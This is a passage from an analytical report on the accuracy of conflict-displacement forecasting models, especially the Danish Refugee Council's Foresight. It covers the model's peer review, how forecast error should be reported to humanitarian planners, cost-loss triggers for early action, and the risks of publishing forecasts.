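The evidence covers annual migration flows from 206 countries to 37 mostly rich ones between 1995 and 2019. Four gravity models explained between 62% and 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the flows. But all four predicted year-to-year changes in the flows less accurately than a constant equal to the average change.

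The high scores were possible because flows differ far more between pairs of countries than from year to year. A model that gave each pair the same number every year explained 93% of the variation, almost as much as the best gravity model. The pooled data could even give the wrong direction for the effect of a factor such as population or income. When researchers estimated the effect from each pair's own history, it had the opposite sign for about half of the pairs.

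Other researchers are more optimistic. *Gravity Models for Global Migration Flows* reports a gravity model that predicts data outside its training sample better than other global models. This supports the approach, but beating other global models is easier than beating each country pair's own average. Most of this migration is also voluntary, so the result is only indirect evidence about flight from war. Still, the same problem can arise in displacement models, as it does in the scores of UNHCR's country model.

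### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is to save every version of the data. In October 2025, UNHCR and IOM introduced a joint method for counting returns to Afghanistan, and UNHCR (2026) warns that cleaning the data may slightly change published figures. Saving each release with a note on how the agencies counted would let modellers run fairer hindcasts and avoid training on false surges like the one in Iran's refugee total. However, an archive can't add conflict onsets to the record, and modellers can't fully reconstruct releases that nobody saved.

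Pooling countries does add onsets, because each country may have had only one or two. The difficulty is that an attack may displace many more people in one country than in another. A common compromise is partial pooling:

Estimated effect = w × (country's own effect) + (1 − w) × (average effect)

w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of observations from the country, and k is larger when countries resemble one another. The estimate for a country with a long record depends mostly on that country's own data. In a country at war for the first time, n is zero, so the model uses the average from other countries' wars. That may be the best estimate available, but the gravity models show that an average can have the wrong sign for a particular case. Only a held-out-country test can show whether the average is good enough. Pooling also combines figures from countries that count displaced people differently,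 so part of the apparent difference between wars may come from how people were counted.

Training only on surges, as Kjærum and Madsen suggested for Foresight, does not add any wars to the training data. In the invented dataset, such a model would still have only 24 examples from two wars, and dropping the quiet months would make the selection problem worse. Collecting more data on tense places where war did not break out would be more useful for forecasting onsets, because a model needs those cases to learn which warning signs are false.

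Phones and satellites could provide displacement figures before the first survey. The Facebook data that Gaskin and Abel used captured the flight of Ukrainians after the Russian invasion. But those data cover only 2019 to 2022, so they include few new wars. A blackout like Iran's would also cut off such data.

Satellites still work when phone networks fail, but their images are hard to convert into numbers of people. Satellite images suggested that Israeli forces destroyed a lot of housing in West Bank refugee camps during large operations that began in January 2025. IDMC left this destruction out of its estimates because access restrictions prevented anyone from verifying its extent. An image of a destroyed house also doesn't show how many people lived there or where they went. People may also flee homes that are still standing, as most of Tehran's population did.

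Modellers need reliable counts of displaced people to convert phone data or satellite images into estimates of displacement, and those counts are often missing. Where they exist, phone data and satellite images could show within days that an exodus has begun. This would improve the second forecast of displacement in a new war, but not the first, which is made before the data arrive.

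## How to report forecast accuracy to humanitarian planners

Because so few new wars are on record, a model's average error is a poor guide to how it will perform in the next one. Planners also need different information for different decisions. A figure that helps planners set next year's budget may be useless for deciding how many tents to store near a border or when to release emergency money.

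### Accuracy for budgets, supplies and triggers

An annual budget depends mainly on the total number of displaced people, most of whom fled in earlier years. The planner needs the typical percentage error, the error of a persistence forecast (which repeats the last figure) and whether the model tends to forecast too high or too low. An agency whose donors have tied their grants to particular countries also needs the error for each country. If a forecast is 100,000 too high for one country and 100,000 too low for another, that agency will have money to spare in the first and run short in the second, while an agency that can move money between countries will have about the right budget overall.

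Storing supplies requires a forecast of new arrivals at a particular place. The best amount to store is usually not the average forecast, because a shortage and a surplus do different amounts of harm:

Share of outcomes to cover = harm from a shortage / (harm from a shortage + harm from a surplus)

If a missing tent does four times as much harm as a surplus one, an agency should store enough tents to meet the need 80% of the time (4 / (4 + 1)). It therefore needs a forecast of the 80th percentile, with evidence that about 80% of past outcomes fell below such forecasts. The ranges that Nair and colleagues describe for Foresight, the Danish Refugee Council's national model, stop at the 75th percentile.

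If an agency releases money automatically, it sets a trigger in advance, such as a 20% chance of a surge. It needs to know how many false alarms and missed surges that trigger would have produced, and whether surges happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. The agency can't learn either from Foresight's average error of 19% on the total number of displaced people.

### The 2020 review of Foresight

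The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data created a peer review process for predictive models in aid work, a field with no established standard for documenting or assessing them. The process has five steps: the developers describe the model, outside experts review it technically, the agency submits a plan for using it, other experts review the ethics, and the Centre issues a final report. In 2020 Foresight went through only the first two. The Centre says nobody could assess the ethical risks because the Council had not yet decided which actions the forecasts would lead to.

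For the first step, the Council and IBM filled in a model card, a standard form covering a model's intended use, development, evaluation and readiness. They listed factors that Foresight did not directly take into account, such as changing border policies. Most usefully, they reported Foresight's error next to the error of a persistence forecast for each horizon.

Other answers on the Centre for Humanitarian Data's form were less informative. Two questions on the form cover what happens if the model produces false alarms or misses. The developers gave no error rates in their answers, which said that the main risks were preparing too much or too little and that planners should use the forecasts alongside other information.

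UNHCR's innovation team, which had worked on the Somali forecasts, carried out the technical review of Foresight, the Danish Refugee Council's displacement forecasting model. The review produced the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Evaluation Matrix* (2020), a table of strengths, weaknesses and recommended actions. The reviewers concluded that Foresight suits mainly protracted crises with good data and does not capture sudden-onset displacement. They also ruled out using it for real-time decisions or to target aid. The Council therefore had a clear warning, about a year and a half before Russia invaded Ukraine, that its forecasts would miss that kind of event.

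The matrix also credits Foresight with strong results in protracted crises and gives Afghanistan as the example. That is too generous, since persistence was about as accurate there. But the reviewers did ask the developers to show what the model added to a simpler one. The Council has since acted on some of their recommendations:

| Recommendation in 2020 | What the Council has published since |
|---|---|
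| Compare the forecasts with a simple linear model | Apparently nothing for its 26 countries |
| Test more countries, including sudden onsets | Average errors for 26 countries, but no separate score for onsets |
| Document how the developers tested the model | A short description of the rolling-origin test |
| Show what the model adds for a specific use | A comparison with humanitarian response plans |
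| Be open with decision-makers about weaknesses | A list of limitations and of the largest misses for 2022 |
| Give guidelines for false alarms and misses | General cautions, but no error rates |

### "A high degree of accuracy"

Public descriptions of Foresight have been less careful than the model card. In their one-page 2021 summary, the Danish Refugee Council and IBM cite "a high degree of accuracy" in Afghanistan and Myanmar, and add that one of the project's funders called it a potential game-changer. They give no error figure or baseline and don't mention the reviewers' conclusion about sudden onsets.

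The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2023* (2023) uses the same phrase twice. To its credit, the Council states on the same page as the first use that the model has limited ability to forecast large surges. But the forecast for Ukraine, which was too low by almost 13 million people, appears only on page 68. The report gives no range for its main finding, a rise of 5.4 million displaced people by the end of 2024.

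"A high degree of accuracy" fairly describes many of the forecasts for long crises, though it also often fits persistence forecasts, which simply assume no change. For new wars, the phrase is badly wrong. The Council could say almost as briefly, "Half of our past forecasts were within 11%, but the model misses new wars."

Journalists pass on a forecast's limits when an agency states them prominently. Free Malaysia Today's *Aid group warns forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million by 2027* (2026) gives the data cut-off and mentions the exclusion of the Middle East war directly under the headline. But like news reports on the 2025 edition, the article presents a net change as the number of people wars will drive from their homes. A plain definition next to the number might have prevented this.

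### Whether the reviews continue

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's review process continued after 2020, but for other kinds of models. The Netherlands Red Cross' *Model Report* (2022) covers a model of typhoon damage to houses in the Philippines. Two further reviews covered triggers for drought aid. One, in Burkina Faso, used a model that the Centre's own team had built.

The other drought review, in Niger, ended in January 2023 and appears to be the latest published. It included the ethical step that Foresight missed. According to the *Model Report* (2023) of Niger's Anticipatory Action Working Group, a false alarm was more tolerable than a miss because the planned activities would help people even without a drought. The reviewers had requested this kind of guidance for Foresight.

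The Centre for Humanitarian Data still has a call for volunteer reviewers on its website, so it may not have ended the scheme. But it seems not to have reviewed a displacement model since. The Centre had planned an ethical review and a final report for Foresight once the model was ready for use. Neither seems to have appeared, although the Council has used Foresight in its planning for years.

Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) helps explain why such reviews are hard to sustain. The nonprofit held workshops with the Centre and found that reviewers worked in their spare time and depended on what the developers submitted. Developers might leave unflattering information off the card or describe an idealised process to attract funding. They also didn't have to make the changes reviewers recommended, whereas academic peer review often requires authors to do so.

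A funder could change these incentives by requiring a completed review before paying for a model's use. CDAC Network's newer *SAFE AI Framework* covers humanitarian AI in general. It includes a transparency card, which records decisions, risks and safeguards throughout a system's life, and technical checks of performance against documented baselines. For displacement models, these checks should include onsets and use persistence as one of the baselines.

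### What users asked for

Foresight's developers interviewed staff in 13 field offices about what they needed. Nair and colleagues report that users wanted timely information, solid analysis and a frank account of the limitations at the start. They preferred percentage errors to measures such as mean squared error, and wanted methodological details only when they needed them. Many also needed a lot of help interpreting confidence intervals.

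Humanitarian planners have good reasons to want forecast accuracy reported briefly and as a percentage. They are busy, and someone ordering food can't use a squared error of 640,000 "squared people". Kjærum and Madsen point out that aid workers already use percentages to compare plans with outcomes. *Bridging the Gap Between Climate Mobility Modeling and Policy Action* (Ober, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about climate-related movement, describing both modellers and policymakers as facing rational constraints.

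But a simple percentage can hide a disaster. The Council published six individual results for 2022, its three largest misses and its three most accurate forecasts. Different summaries of the same six forecasts give very different impressions:

| Summary | Error |
|---|---|
| Median percentage error | 12% |
| Mean percentage error | 25% |
| Total number of people missed, as a share of all the people displaced | 54% |

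The last figure is so high because Ukraine accounts for almost nine-tenths of the people missed. The median is most useful to a planner in a typical long crisis, and the last figure to someone managing emergency stocks worldwide. The six forecasts are the extremes, so none of the three figures describes Foresight's accuracy in general.

A good compromise is to report two accuracy figures, one for ordinary years and one for surges. The second figure adds one line, and planners can use it to judge when to stop relying on the forecast. Kbah and Gralla concluded that continued evaluation was critical to building trust in Foresight. An agency that withholds the surge figure will probably lose that trust when the next war starts, although some modellers may worry that publishing it will put users off.

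### When a warning is worth acting on

The reviewers also recommended scoring Foresight according to how much risk decision-makers were willing to accept. The cost-loss rule is a standard way to do this. Suppose that acting early costs C and averts a loss of L if people flee. If the probability of flight is p, acting averts an average loss of p × L, so it is worthwhile when

p > C / L

If acting costs 1 and averts a loss (L) of 5, the trigger is 1/5, or 20%. L includes only the loss that early action would avert, so if a surge would cause a loss of 10 and early supplies would prevent half of it, L is 5.

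At a probability of exactly 20%, the agency should expect four false alarms for every correct warning and still break even. Planners who see four wasted responses may conclude that the model has failed, so the accuracy statement should include the number of false alarms to expect.

The rule works only if the probabilities are right. The table shows what happens if a model gives a 30% chance of flight in each of 100 cases and the agency acts every time:

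| Cases in which people flee | Cost of acting | Loss averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | −50 |

In the bottom row, the model is overconfident and half of the money is wasted. Henningsen's UNHCR model also seems overconfident about sudden increases. Planners can correct for overconfidence if they have the model's record. If its 30% warnings have come true only 10% of the time, they should treat the next one as 10% and not act. If the probabilities are too low, the agency fails to act when it should.

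The best warning level depends on the loss as well as on the model. The EconAI team's model of new refugee crises made 8 warnings at its strict level, 7 of them correct, and 206 at its loose level, 39 of them correct. If every action costs 1 and every crisis is equally serious, the net benefit is:

| Loss averted per crisis | Strict level | Loose level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | −11 |
| 10 | 62 | 184 |

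Two agencies using the same model should set different warning levels if false alarms and misses have different consequences for them. Planners can choose a level from a table of correct warnings, false alarms and misses at several levels, but not from a single accuracy score.

An agency can even do best by ignoring a model that is right most of the time. In the Burkina Faso test, the Council's provincial model gave no signal to act in 169 cases, but displacement rose by more than 1,200 people in 53 of them (31%). An agency with a 20% trigger would therefore have done better to act in every province every time.

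Some actions are useful even if nobody flees, which lowers the trigger, the forecast probability at which acting is worthwhile. If a needs assessment costs 1, provides a benefit of 0.8 whether or not people flee, and prevents a further loss of 5 if they do, its net cost is 0.2 and the trigger falls to 0.2/5, or 4%. This could justify low-cost preparation in a country with a small but real risk of its first war.

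Other actions, such as a public warning, do harm if the forecast is wrong. If this harm is H, the trigger becomes

p > (C + H) / (L + H)

When H is 2, it rises from 20% to about 43% (3/7). Kjærum and Madsen's plan to require local confirmation for riskier steps follows the same logic without the formula.

The hardest part is putting a value on L, because the losses include illness and death. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2019) suggested in its draft framework that developers might have to adjust a model where a miss would be unacceptable to the people affected. That is sensible, but an agency with a limited budget can't treat every miss as unacceptable. It still has to choose a trigger, and it should write down the values it assumed so that others can challenge them.

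### A one-page accuracy statement

Planners could get most of what they need from a single page that comes with every forecast and starts with the forecast's limits. The example below is for the 2026 edition of Foresight. The Danish Refugee Council lists the countries covered, and the other entries come from its earlier publications and the official outcomes.

| Item | Foresight, 2026 edition |
|---|---|
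| Suitable use | Annual planning in crises already under way; not for new wars or for choosing where in a country to send aid |
| Target | Total number of people displaced from each country by conflict at the end of 2026 and 2027, after returns |
| Data cut-off | End of 2025, before the Middle East war of 2026 |
| Countries not covered | All except 26; the gaps include Iran, Lebanon, Haiti, Cambodia and Thailand |
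| Error beside persistence | Foresight: mean 19%, median 11% in 214 past forecasts. Persistence: no public figure |
| Error on change | No public figure |
| Results for onsets alone | No public figure |
| False alarms and misses | No public figure for any trigger; about 60% of forecasts were too low |
| Interval coverage | No public figure |
| Past published forecasts | Ukraine, end of 2022: forecast 940,000, outcome 13.8 million |
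| | Sudan, end of 2023: forecast 4.78 million, outcome 10.8 million |
| | Change in 2025: forecast +4.2 million for 27 countries, outcome −5.4 million worldwide |

The last outcome is the fall in forced displacement that UNHCR announced in June 2026, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Number of forcibly displaced people dips to 118 million*. A full statement would list every forecast the Council has published, because three chosen examples can make the forecasts look more or less accurate than they are. It would also give the model version used for each forecast.

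Five entries have gaps, most of which the Council could fill from the forecasts and outcomes it already has. To calculate the error on change, it would compare the forecast rise or fall with the actual one, both in numbers of people. To calculate interval coverage, it would count how many outcomes fell inside the stated range. If there are too few onsets for a meaningful average, it should list each one with its forecast.

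Even with the gaps, the page is more useful than an average error alone. A planner in Yemen can see that Foresight is probably a reasonable starting point, while one in Lebanon can see that Foresight has no forecast for that country. Planners preparing for a possible new war can see that nobody has shown the model to work in new wars.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

When agencies act on a forecast and prevent displacement, the model can appear less accurate than it is. The Council's programme for acting on provincial forecasts aims partly to avert crises, according to the Anticipation Hub. Suppose a model issues 20 warnings, 14 of which would have come true without intervention. If peace talks prevent displacement in four of those 14 places, only 10 warnings will come true, and the model's precision will appear to be 50% instead of 70%.

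This is a serious problem for local triggers linked to peace talks, but a much smaller one for most other uses. Storing tents helps people who flee. It may affect where they go, but it usually doesn't change how many flee. An annual forecast for Sudan is very unlikely to have changed the course of the war. Developers therefore shouldn't use this problem to excuse errors in national forecasts.

For local triggers, an agency should record each warning, what it did in response and when. It can then score the warnings that led to preventive action separately, but it should not count a warning as correct just because the predicted displacement did not happen.

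### When a forecast could endanger people

Publishing a forecast can also harm the people it concerns. In the podcast *Is it possible to predict future forced displacement?* (Ismail, Kjærum and colleagues), the Council's Alexander Kjærum says the developers feared governments might use their forecasts to close borders. They decided to forecast how many people would be displaced, but not where they would go.

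That decision reduced the risk but did not remove it, since a government can often guess which border people will cross. The Council has also published rough estimates of where refugees will go, assuming that future refugees will be distributed like current ones. In its 2023 edition, it estimated that Europe and North America together would host only 86,000 more displaced people by the end of 2024. That estimate could calm fears about migration, but a larger one might have increased them.

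Local forecasts are more dangerous because they can identify a town and a month. Kjærum and Madsen warn that authorities may see a forecast as criticism of their ability to protect civilians, or think that an aid agency is encouraging people to leave. Sharing the forecast with the authorities first might help, but not where they are a party to the conflict. However, withholding a correct forecast leaves people less time to prepare.

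These dangers justify restricting some current forecasts, but not hiding how accurate past ones were. An agency could give each local forecast to an independent body on the day it is issued, then release it with the outcome once the danger has passed. Outsiders could still check that nobody had changed the forecasts or left out the failures. If even old forecasts would put people at risk, the independent body could publish only the numbers of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, without naming the places.
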